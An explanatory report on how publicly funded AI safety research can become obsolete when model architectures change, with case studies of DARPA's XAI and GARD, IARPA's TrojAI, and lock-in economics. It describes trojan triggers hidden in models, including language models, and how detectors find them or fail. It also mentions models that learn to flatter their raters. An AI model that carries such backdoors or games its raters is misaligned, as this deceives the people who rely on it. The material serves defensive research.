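# Public funding of AI safety research tied to one model architecture, and the risk that it becomes obsolete

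## AI architectures, safety research and the public money behind it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Companies, charities and universities pay for much of this work, and governments have recently begun to fund it too, usually through programmes that last several years. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, release new ones within months and sometimes change how they build them. By the third or fourth year of a programme, a government can therefore have paid for research on a kind of system that few people still use.

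How likely the research is to become obsolete depends on which part of an AI system it relies on, and the word "architecture" often leaves that unclear. Policy documents use it for the structure of the neural network, the quantity that developers train the network to improve, and the way people use the finished model. Engineers mostly reserve it for the network's structure, and usually call the other two the training objective and system design. Any one of the three can change without changing the others.

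### The network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and typically outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Most of today's language models are based on the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, and it sets the weights by comparing the token's "query" vector with a "key" vector from each of those tokens. With the queries, keys and information (the "values") stacked into matrices Q, K and V, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the number of entries in a key vector and softmax turns scores into weights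 that add up to one. A text of n tokens needs on the order of n² comparisons, so long texts require a lot of computation.

A mixture-of-experts model changes another part of the layer. It replaces the large block of parameters that processes every token in an ordinary transformer with many such blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore hold many more parameters than it uses at any one step. Most of these models keep attention, so they are also transformers.

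A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a state, a fixed-size summary of what it has read. State-space models belong to the same family. In their simplest form, they compute the state at step t as hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, where xₜ is the incoming token as a vector and A and B are matrices of parameters. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but everything earlier in the text has to fit into the state, so some developers combine recurrent or state-space layers with attention.

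A diffusion language model starts with masked or scrambled text and corrects many positions at once over a series of passes, instead of adding one token at a time. The network that makes the corrections is often itself a transformer. "Diffusion" therefore describes how a model is trained and generates text at least as much as it describes the model's structure, and a policy paper that lists it as a rival to the transformer mixes two meanings of "architecture".

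### The training objective and the system design

Developers first train most language models to predict the next token. They adjust the parameters to minimize −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over a vast body of text, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. Later stages add reinforcement learning, in which the developer raises the model's average score on some reward, such as one for winning human raters' approval or writing software that passes its tests. Neither objective contains a term for attention, so a developer can replace a transformer with a state-space model and keep both. A researcher who worries that models learn to flatter their raters would have the same worry about the new model.

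System design is what people build around the model. The same parameters can power a chatbot, an agent that plans and operates software by itself, or a guardrail, which is a separate check that can block another AI system's output or action.

A programme can bind itself to one of these and stay free of the others. Take LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, and to which Canada and Germany have promised money. In its funding announcement LawZero (2026) contrasts frontier systems that act autonomously with Scientist AI, its planned system for giving evidence-based answers without goals of its own. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, makes the same contrast there when he calls the approach an alternative to autonomous agents. This is a commitment about system design. It reaches some way into training as well, since LawZero will need an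 objective that does not instil goals, but the announcement names no type of network at all. If the industry left the transformer next year, the plan as LawZero describes it would stand. If it turned out that buyers wanted only agents, the plan would be in trouble whatever network lay underneath. (LawZero's engineers have presumably picked some network to work with, so the freedom may be smaller in the laboratory than in the press release.)

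By contrast, research on attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention inside a transformer, applies whether the model chats or takes actions, but a network without attention has no such heads to study.

### What safety research covers

The methods differ in how much access they need to a system's internals. A behavioural test needs very little, because the tester only sets tasks and records the outputs. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, puts such evaluations at the core of the field's empirical method and lists weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and deception among their subjects. A question about nerve agents works on any network that can read it, but a test of how an AI agent handles a company's servers requires a system that can act as an agent.

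Other researchers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, for signs of a bad plan. This works only while models keep writing such text in a form people can follow. Training methods try to make a model refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty by changing the training objective and data. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. Researchers record the numbers that pass between layers, look for patterns that match some concept, and then alter those numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The network's structure starts to matter a good deal here, because it determines which numbers there are to record.

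Formal verification, the most mathematical kind of safety research, aims to prove that a system meets a stated specification. Some researchers verify the network itself, proving for example that every input within a certain range produces an output within certain bounds. These proofs usually follow the network's calculation layer by layer, so they depend closely on what the layers are. They have been practicable mainly for networks far smaller than frontier models. Other researchers work on verifying what AI systems produce. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a planned open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can write code, control systems and models together with guarantees of their correctness. A program that checks proofs applies the same rules whether a transformer, a diffusion model or a person wrote them.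 A grant labelled "formal verification" may therefore fund research that is tied very closely to one network or hardly at all.

Some AI safety research has little to do with how models compute. Kraprayoon's priorities include protecting model weights (the parameters) from theft, securing data centres and the hardware supply chain, and studying interactions among many agents and how their failures spread. Server-room security does not become obsolete when the model architecture changes, although research on interacting agents would lose much of its value if people stopped deploying agents.

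### How public money reaches the research

Kraprayoon gives the usual economic case for public funding, which is that companies will fix the faults that drive away customers but will spend too little on experimental work with no early commercial use. Kraprayoon also warns that slow procedures could leave government efforts permanently behind. Both the speed of these procedures and who picks the research topic depend on the form of funding.

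With open grants, researchers choose which architecture to study. A funder publishes a call, applicants propose their own projects, and reviewers rank them. A decision ordinarily takes six months from the deadline and the grant often runs for two or three years, so the full results may come three years or more after the call, with first papers sooner. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) joined a British scheme for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The scheme offers grants of up to C$1.8 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, along with computing resources beyond what universities normally have and venture capital from private funders. Grants of this size spread the money over many projects, so a change of architecture might ruin a few and leave the others unaffected.

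Funders can shorten the wait by skipping most outside review, as the US National Science Foundation can with two small-grant schemes, EAGER and RAPID. These grants usually pay for a year or two of work. Kraprayoon wants more AI safety research funded this way and cites a predecessor scheme in which more than 10% of projects were linked to transformative results. That figure is encouraging about quality, but it is not evidence about speed, and the projects were not specifically about AI safety.

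In a directed programme, the funder picks the topic. A programme director writes a thesis about what should be possible, divides the work into technical areas, and contracts teams to reach milestones in each. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made this approach famous. Its programmes typically take three to five years from call to final demonstration, with interim results before then. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a British example. Its current technical areas are tooling (developing a toolkit) and applications (trying the toolkit on real cybersecurity problems). ARIA's call for proposals in applications was open until 1 July 2026, with one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for teams that attack them.

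This form of funding ties many teams to one person's theory of where the technology is going, so if the theory is wrong, all of them are affected. It also gives someone the authority to admit the mistake, as when ARIA dropped a machine-learning strand of the programme in November 2025.

State institutes can start research without a call for proposals. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own researchers and tests new models, in some cases before their release. First results can follow within weeks of a company granting access. Managers can also move staff to a new subject without rewriting a contract. Longer studies take as long as they would at a university. The categories overlap, since an institute can also run its own grant schemes.

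Finally, a government can back a single organisation. Where clear milestones are achievable, Kraprayoon recommends one version of this, the focused research organisation, which is set up to solve one technical problem. LawZero is a larger and more open-ended bet. It became a corporation only in May 2025. In February 2026 the two governments named its work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The commitment of up to C$300 million followed on 16 September, seven months after that first public mention, which is quick for a sum of that size. LawZero refers to a technical roadmap but does not say when Scientist AI should work, how many years the money will cover, or how much each country will contribute.

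Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) confirms that both governments announced an investment, but sources differ on the amount. *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"* (2026), a news agency report in Estado de Minas, says the two countries pledged C$300 million, while LawZero, which is well placed to know, writes "up to" C$300 million. It is safest to treat the figure as a maximum. Part of the money will fund a dedicated computing facility in Canada, and part will fund a larger research team, with an office in Berlin. If the facility uses general-purpose AI chips, it could later run another kind of network, but a team that has spent years on one approach is harder to convert.

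### Public budgets beside company spending

These sums are tiny compared with what the largest technology companies spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running tally, adds up the capital spending that four companies expect for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, which is consistent with the figure of about $725 billion that circulated earlier in the year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same numbers for Amazon and Microsoft from the companies' own statements.

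Very roughly, £59 million is US$80 million and C$300 million is US$215 million. At $730 billion a year, the four companies together spend about $83 million an hour. The public sums have to last for years, but the companies spend as much as the whole Safeguarded AI budget in an hour and as much as LawZero's maximum in under three.

This comparison covers capital spending, not safety budgets. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets, which at these companies are mostly data centres and the machines inside them. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, puts the four companies' spending for the third quarter of 2026 at $207 billion, most of it on chips and server sites. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment and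 35% on data centres themselves. Some of the four companies' total is unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion.

The capital spending figures indicate the companies' resources. A company with that much hardware can run experiments on frontier models that no university could afford, and if it wants a tool that a public programme is also building, it can probably afford to build its own. Public researchers may depend on the same companies for access to the models they study, which is why Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies contribute access and computing credits. The figures do not show how much the companies spend on safety. Safety researchers' salaries are mostly an operating cost, so doubling or dismissing the safety staff would hardly change a company's capital spending. The figures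 also do not separate the servers that run safety experiments from those that serve customers.

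## What it means for safety research to become obsolete

A rich company can make a public research project pointless by building the same tool first or by no longer using the kind of model the tool was meant for. People call the project obsolete in both cases, and they use the word for at least three other outcomes. A funder has good reason to distinguish these outcomes, because each calls for a different remedy and only one follows directly from a change of architecture.

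In a hypothetical project, a government pays a university team to write a detector for tampered image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. The tampering adds a hidden trigger. For example, a network labels road signs correctly until somebody puts a small yellow sticker on one, and then it reports a speed limit whatever the sign is. The detector examines a network and estimates whether it contains such a trigger.

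If a company releases an equally good detector before the team finishes, it has overtaken the team's work. The work then has almost no additionality, which is the part of a result that would not have come about without the funding. This is true even if nobody has found a flaw in the team's detector and there are still plenty of classifiers to inspect.

If people stop using image classifiers of that kind, the detector will still find triggers in the old networks as well as it did before, but nobody will have a reason to look for them. A change of architecture alone can cause this.

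A later researcher might refute the work by showing that the detector never responded to triggers and had instead picked up a quirk in how the team produced its tampered examples. In that case the detector never worked, and changes in technology didn't cause its failure. A better method might also replace the detector by catching more of the same triggers in the same networks. Unlike an overtaken detector, a replaced one was useful for years, and the people who developed its successor probably learned from it, though the distinction is less clear if the successor appears a month later. Finally, the detector might remain valid but go unused because it takes a week to run or because no agency considers the inspection its job.

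A funder can reduce the risk of research being overtaken by working faster or by choosing subjects that companies neglect. Neither helps against refutation, which calls for harsher testing. Putting unused work into practice takes engineers and a customer. Replacement hardly needs a remedy, since a healthy field should produce it. Methods that carry over to new kinds of network protect against loss of target but do very little about the other problems.

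A research programme produces many things, and some can become obsolete while others remain useful. Three American programmes took shape between 2015 and 2019, when research on the reliability of neural networks dealt mainly with image classifiers. By the time language models had become the main subject, one programme had just ended and two were still running.

### XAI

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme, XAI, in 2015, started four years of research in 2017 and ended it in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). The agency wanted AI systems that could explain their output to the people who depend on them, such as an analyst whose software recommends one report out of thousands for a closer look. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a DARPA web page from the middle of the programme, lists two kinds of machine learning as test areas, classification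 and reinforcement learning. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Charles River Analytics, which led one team, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. If the other contracts were similar, the programme cost tens of millions of dollars.

Several of the techniques suited the image networks of the time. A saliency map, for example, colours the pixels that most affected a label, so a user can see whether the network recognised a boat by its hull or by the surrounding water. Network dissection matches single units in a network to visual concepts by checking which parts of a picture make each unit respond. Both work well enough when a network gives one picture one label. But a language model that writes a page of medical advice makes hundreds of choices in a row, and a coloured map for each choice would not help the patient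 understand why the page recommends surgery. DARPA closed the programme about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so its teams hardly had to face this problem.

The saliency maps therefore became less useful, though hospitals and factories still use image classifiers. The findings about people have remained more relevant. XAI researchers ran user studies with roughly 12,700 participants. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports four lessons from one team's own work. Explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation. Many reinforcement-learning agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. Causal models allow rich explanations, but it is not always obvious how to present them. Human subjects formed wildly wrong ideas of how the AI worked, and these were often hard to correct. Only the finding about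 brittle agents is specific to one kind of AI system, and the brittleness may come more from the training than from the network. The finding about wrong ideas should also concern anyone who releases a chatbot to the public.

XAI also weakened one of its own founding assumptions. DARPA had expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain, but some teams found that training a network to produce explanations could improve its performance, so performance and explainability are not always in tension. The psychologists' plan for a computational model of human explanation failed outright, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

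The final deliverable was a software toolkit, and its website, XAITK, is still public. That is weak evidence that anyone still uses the toolkit, because a website can stay up for years without visitors.

### GARD

DARPA's next programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with inputs altered to make a model err. In its launch notice, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software took for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, in what Intel called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the programme's planned final year, and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

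Defences in this field were often refuted. DARPA's budget documents, quoted by DefenseScoop, describe the existing techniques as brittle and attribute this to a focus on individual attacks and weak testing methods. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reports the agency's remark that researchers were growing pessimistic because defences seemed harder to develop than attacks. A new attack could defeat a defence even if the networks stayed the same.

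Perhaps for that reason, GARD's lasting products are mostly equipment for testing. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four:

- Armory, a platform on which researchers run defences against attacks under repeatable conditions
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors
- a set of self-study materials from Google, with "test dummies" that represent common ideas for defences

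A testbed stays useful even in a year when every defence fails, but public funding can add less to it than it appears to. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that ART began outside GARD as a platform for sharing work among academics. GARD set out to mature it, so public money paid for the improvement, but some version of the library would have existed anyway.

GARD's description of the threat fits language models poorly. DARPA wrote of imperceptible changes that lead a classifier to alter its response. Someone who tries to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions seldom cares whether the trick is visible, and the response is a long text with no single correct label to check it against. ART's categories of attack fit better because they describe the attacker's aim, which may be to mislead a model, corrupt its training data, copy it, or infer what data it learned from. Language models are vulnerable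 to all four, though code written for classifiers may not run on them. APRICOT applies only to vision.

But the problem GARD studied still mattered to its own customer, the military. In 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, explained the programme with the example of a sticker that could make an algorithm mistake a tank for a school bus, and armies still use cameras to identify tanks. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Turek said that they could be customised for military use, which leaves open whether anyone has done so. If nobody has, the tools are valid but unused, and better foresight about architectures would not have helped. People can also outlast programmes, as Turek did when he took over XAI in 2019 and five years later held a senior post in the office that ran GARD.

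### TrojAI

TrojAI was a large, real version of the imaginary detector project. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could inspect a finished AI model and tell whether it contained a trojan, a hidden trigger like the yellow sticker. IARPA's *TrojAI* page dates the call for proposals to May 2019 and gives no budget. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, says that research began in 2020 and that IARPA added a second phase in 2022. The end date is less clear. The latest test round named in the report is from October 2024, but *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* (2025), an article posted by Peraton, one of the contractors, described the programme as "nearing completion" in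 May 2025.

In each round, government testers, mainly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained a batch of clean models and a batch with trojans. Contractors submitted detectors, and the testers ran them on models the contractors had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The June 2020 round used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that judge the sentiment of a text, pick out names and answer questions in 2021, object detectors and malware classifiers in 2022, game-playing agents in 2023, and large language models in April 2024.

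Two approaches to detection emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models and when there are reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the input that sets off the trojan. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew.

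They write that large language models make "traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible", because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and an attacker can now use an abstract idea or the direction a conversation takes as the trigger.

Architecture explains little of this. Although the programme's image work relied on convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, the transformer was already in use. BERT, an influential transformer for text, came out in October 2018, four months before IARPA first briefed prospective contractors. Between 2019 and 2024, the models became vastly larger and began to write free text, where earlier ones had picked a label.

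The programme's own results also suggest that "obsolete" is too strong a word, at least for small models with simple triggers. The testers scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5. In the April 2024 round, where the triggers were fixed phrases that each worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. When the testers tried the same four detectors on language models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. The second test used only twelve models, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the detectors had learned to find one rather obvious sort of trojan.

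Detectors did better in a check on an earlier round, where the median detector lost less than 0.05 on question-answering models from 2023 when the triggers became unreliable. Neither result provides much evidence about frontier models, since the programme did not test models with more than seven billion parameters.

A sensitivity analysis by Reese and colleagues weakens the case for blaming architecture. It found that many detectors held up when the network's architecture or source data varied, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the properties of the trigger. A developer can change all of these without changing the network's structure. Detectors also tended to overfit to peculiarities of the models in a given round. That is a mild form of refutation, and it would have happened even if nobody had ever invented a new network.

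Moving between kinds of task was hard, though. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it even when the general idea stayed the same. Limited access to models also slowed them down. Researchers can't use a method that reads a model's parameters until someone releases them, and Reese and colleagues date the start of their work on large language models to February 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers, fourteen months before the April 2024 round.

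Besides detectors, the programme left behind public datasets and a public leaderboard. The US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* entry also lists leftover models that were never used in a round, with a warning that they should not be considered high quality. An XAI team used TrojAI data to test a tool for inspecting poisoned training sets. Reese and colleagues claim that the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did.

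Some findings do not depend on any one kind of model and should be useful to whoever builds the next detector. Clean networks often develop triggers by themselves. For instance, a classifier may learn to associate grass with cows. These "natural trojans" cause false alarms, and an attacker could exploit them like planted ones. The testers also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

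The three programmes suggest that loss of target is usually a matter of degree. Image classifiers remained in use after language models arrived, but they were no longer central to AI safety. That change matters a lot to a funder concerned with frontier models, but little to an army that wants to recognise tanks.

### Why development time matters

How much use a funder gets from a technique also depends on how long it takes to develop. Suppose that a design in use this year stays in use next year with probability s, and that the same probability applies every year after that. The chance that the design is still in use in year k is then sᵏ. If people first use the technique in year d, the expected number of years of use is the sum of these chances from year d onwards:

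sᵈ + sᵈ⁺¹ + sᵈ⁺² + … = sᵈ/(1−s)

The values of s and d in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Chance that the design survives each year (s) | First use in year 1 | First use in year 3 | First use in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 years | 0.25 years | 0.06 years |
| 0.8 | 4.0 years | 2.56 years | 1.64 years |
| 0.95 | 19 years | about 17 years | about 15 years |

Each year of delay multiplies the expected use by s. Extending development from one year to three reduces the expected use by 36% if s = 0.8, but by only about 10% if s = 0.95. A slow programme is therefore a much more serious problem if designs are replaced quickly than if they last for decades.

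With s = 0.8 and d = 3, the average is 2.56 years of use, but there is about a 49% chance that the design disappears before anyone uses the technique. If the design survives the delay, the expected use is five years, the same as if the technique had been ready at once. The delay therefore lowers the average only by raising the chance that the technique is never used.

In the formula, d is the time to first use, and a long programme can keep d short by releasing results early. TrojAI held its first round on image classifiers thirteen months after its call for proposals, although its round on large language models came about five years after the call.

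The formula also assumes that a technique becomes unusable when its design is replaced. If it instead carries over to the next design with probability t, at no cost, its yearly probability of remaining usable is s + (1−s)t, which replaces s in the formula. With s = 0.8 and t = 0.5, that probability rises to 0.9, and the expected use of a technique that takes three years to develop rises from 2.56 years to 7.3. Finishing two years earlier, without any transfer, would raise it only to 4.0. In this example, a funder gains more expected use by choosing methods that transfer than by speeding up development, although adapting a method always has some cost, which the example ignores.

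The model is crude in other ways. It does not account for old designs staying in use in banks and hospitals long after researchers lose interest in them, or for a new design being more likely to disappear within a year than one that has already lasted ten. It also counts only years of use, so it leaves out the value of the people a programme trained and the mistakes it exposed.

### The argument that the money is wasted

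The case against funding safety research on a single architecture has four steps:

1. The leading design changes before the work pays off.
2. The work depends on the old design.
3. Adapting it to the new design costs about as much as starting again.
4. Little else of value remains, such as datasets, test methods or trained people.

So the money was largely wasted.

All four steps of the argument have to hold. If the leading design lasts, the other steps don't matter, and research that depended heavily on the old design is still useful if it can be adapted cheaply. The argument also covers only research that loses its value because the design it studied is no longer used. A public programme can waste its money even when every step is false, if a company would have built the same thing at the same time.

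A funding decision that looks wasteful in hindsight may still have been a good one. In 2019 IARPA could not have known which models its users would depend on in 2024, and a tool for the models then in use had some value as insurance. To show that the decision was bad, a critic has to show that the funder ignored a risk it could have seen, or that a more adaptable project was available for the same money.

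The steps about adaptation and leftover value are matters of degree. Suppose that 40% of a project's value doesn't depend on the design, and that adapting the rest costs half as much as redoing it. A change of design then destroys 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of what the project produced, measured by replacement cost. That is a real loss, but far from "largely wasted". To reach 80%, a critic would need both numbers to be extreme, for instance with only 10% of the value independent of the design and adaptation costing about nine-tenths as much as starting again. TrojAI should be a good source of actual figures, since its teams moved their detectors from one kind of model to another several times. Reese and colleagues call the effort significant, but give no figure in hours or dollars.

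## How public programmes become tied to one design

Each time TrojAI moved to a new kind of model, its teams had to rework their detectors, and IARPA paid for that work. Another funder might have stayed with the old models. Economists call it lock-in when past commitments make it costly to switch to a better design. Their theory is mainly about markets, where many buyers choose separately, so it does not directly apply to a ministry that makes one decision for everybody.

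### Arthur's example

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the standard version of the theory in the 1980s. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considers technologies with increasing returns, which pay a new user more when more people have already adopted them. This can happen because engineers learn from experience with a technology and improve it, or because people who share a standard can exchange things with each other. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, illustrates the danger with two technologies, A and B:

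| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

A is worth 10 + 0.1n to someone who chooses it after n others have, and B is worth 4 + 0.3n. The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. For the second person, A is worth 10.1, while B is still worth 4 because nobody has chosen it. The gap widens with every choice, so everyone chooses A. After a hundred people have chosen A, it is worth 20 to the next person, but B would be worth 34 if the same hundred people had chosen it instead.

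Each adopter takes the better of the two options on offer, but the group still ends up poorer. If everyone keeps the payoff they got on the day they chose, a hundred adopters of A collect a total of 1,495, while a hundred adopters of B would have collected 1,885, about 26% more.

A government that knew the whole table could pay people to choose B, but a small subsidy would achieve nothing. If it offered the first adopter 5, B would be worth 9, which is still less than 10. It would have to pay the first adopter the full gap of 6, the next 5.7, then 5.4, and so on for twenty people, at a total cost of about 63. After that, B would need no more subsidy. If the government waited until fifty people had chosen A, the gap would start at 11, and closing it would take 37 subsidised adopters and cost about 207. In Arthur's account, governments therefore face an awkward choice, since small subsidies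 do not revive the technology that has fallen behind and large ones can drive out the leading one.

Chance plays no part in the example, because all the adopters are alike, but it matters a great deal in the model Arthur analyses at length. There, half the adopters naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each group values its favourite five points above the alternative, and each adoption of a technology adds one point to its value for the next person. At first everyone follows their own taste. But if a chance run of A-lovers pushes A's lead above five adoptions, even the B-lovers switch to A, and from then on nobody chooses B. An observer who knows everybody's preferences can predict that one technology will win, but not which one.

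Increasing returns do not always last. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience level off, both technologies can survive. Some technologies also become less attractive as they spread. His example is hydroelectric power, because the best dam sites are used first.

Research on an AI architecture probably has increasing returns for a long time. Once thousands of people study transformers, a new student can find free software, trained models and a supervisor who knows the subject. A student who prefers another architecture has to build many of these tools alone, and may reasonably decide not to study it.

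### A government as the first customer

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses the theory to explain why most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows down the neutrons. Engineers in the 1950s could also choose other designs, including gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors. The US Navy chose light water for its submarine reactors and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to order reactors, the light-water design was years ahead, and it was well established by the time its rivals were ready for sale. An article in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* accepts this explanation and adds that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power.

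The Navy may well have chosen correctly, because a submarine needs a compact reactor. A power station has much more room. On this account, the trouble began when a buyer with a narrow and urgent need paid for early reactor development, and later buyers with different needs adopted the same design.

Showing that the result was bad is harder. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, but gas-cooled reactors have never had as many orders or as many decades of development. The claim therefore compares a mature technology with an estimate of what a neglected one might have become. Almost every claim of harmful lock-in has this weakness, and two economists have based much of their work on this objection.

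### How common is harmful lock-in?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that the past constrains the present. They object when people use this obvious fact to support the much bolder claim that markets often get stuck with the wrong product when they could have had a better one. They distinguish three situations.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases in which an early choice persists. In the first, the persistence does no harm. For example, a factory picks a system for powering its machines and keeps it for decades, knowing from the start that it would. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis call this regrettable but not inefficient. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible option and did not take it, even though the gain would have exceeded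 the cost of changing. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this case as a failure. The three cases can be called harmless persistence, honest mistakes and avoidable mistakes.

Arthur's table can describe any of the three, depending on how many people adopt and what they know. With only a few adopters, A is simply the better choice. If many people adopt and none of them can see the table, choosing A is an honest mistake. If everyone can see it, the outcome depends on how the payoffs work. With a telephone network, early users also gain when others join later, so once everyone expects more than thirty users they can all safely choose B. With a technology whose early users never get the later improvements, everyone would rather wait and let someone else go first. (In that case the group as a whole gains from B only if the number of adopters is large enough. Liebowitz and Margolis put the threshold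 at fifty, but adding up payoffs that rise evenly gives about sixty.)

A mistake is avoidable only if somebody knows that B is better and still fails to profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is rare, because technologies often have owners. The owner of B can give the first customers a discount and recover the money from later ones. In the example, an outlay of 63 would be enough to establish B, and B would be worth almost 34 to the hundredth customer.

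Liebowitz and Margolis's best evidence is the contest between two formats for home video recorders, Betamax and VHS. They found that the two machines were technically very similar, except that VHS used a larger cassette and could always record for longer. Sony's Betamax had almost a monopoly in the United States for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record a whole football game, was outselling it within months of the arrival of RCA's VHS machine in 1977. These findings contradict the popular account of lock-in, in which the better Betamax lost because VHS happened to get ahead.

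One contest can't show how often lock-in does harm. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) concludes that there is no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked into inferior options. But it adds that less is known about choices made outside markets, which is where public research programmes operate.

A public programme could do better or worse than Arthur's adopters. Unlike them, a ministry can decide for everybody at once. If it knew the payoffs in the table, it would choose B despite the low early ones. But the owner of a better research design can't pay for the ministry to switch and then profit from the change. A rival laboratory can usually only complain, and officials may reasonably suspect that it wants the grant for itself. When a public programme gets stuck, the cause is therefore more likely to be its own contracts, purchases and politics than a failure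 of coordination among thousands of people.

### What ties a programme in particular

A programme often first becomes tied to one design through a few words in the call for proposals. A call for "ways to detect deception in AI systems" lets applicants choose which kind of network to study. With a call for "ways to detect deception from the attention heads of transformers", specialists in transformers will apply, the funder will look for reviewers who understand transformers, and the wording will end up in the contracts. Changing it later may be unfair to those who lost the competition or never entered because of the narrow wording, so the lawyers may want a new competition. A narrow call does produce results that are easier to compare, and when the problem really is about attention heads, it attracts more specific proposals than a vague call would.

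Milestones can also tie a programme to one design when officials write them years ahead and pay on delivery. A team that promised to reach a certain speed on a particular machine gets paid for doing so, even if nobody needs the machine any more. Milestones that measure the outcome are less of a problem. TrojAI's detection score applied to any kind of model, so IARPA could keep it and change the models from one round to the next. Milestones also make staged funding possible, because they give reviewers something to judge progress against.

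Hardware ties a programme to a design only to the extent that the hardware is specialised. A chip that can run only one kind of calculation is nearly worthless once researchers stop using that calculation.

Money already spent on equipment can also be a good reason to stay with a design. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a company that keeps an old machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Similarly, suppose a research programme has spent £30 million on a tool for one architecture. Finishing it would cost another £10 million and produce something worth £15 million, a gain of £5 million. Starting again on a better architecture would cost £40 million and produce something worth £50 million, a gain of £10 million. The £30 million is gone in both cases, so the programme should switch. If starting again would cost £48 million, the gain would be only £2 million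 and the programme should stay, even though the other architecture is better. Nobody knows these values with much confidence, so a programme's supporters can easily find numbers that favour staying.

The people who support keeping a programme's original design are often its own staff. A researcher who has spent six years on one kind of network would be a beginner in another. The people best qualified to judge the work at a mid-term review usually come from the same small field, and some of them supervise students who hope to get jobs in it. These reviewers can be too optimistic without being dishonest, since most of them went into the field because they believed in it.

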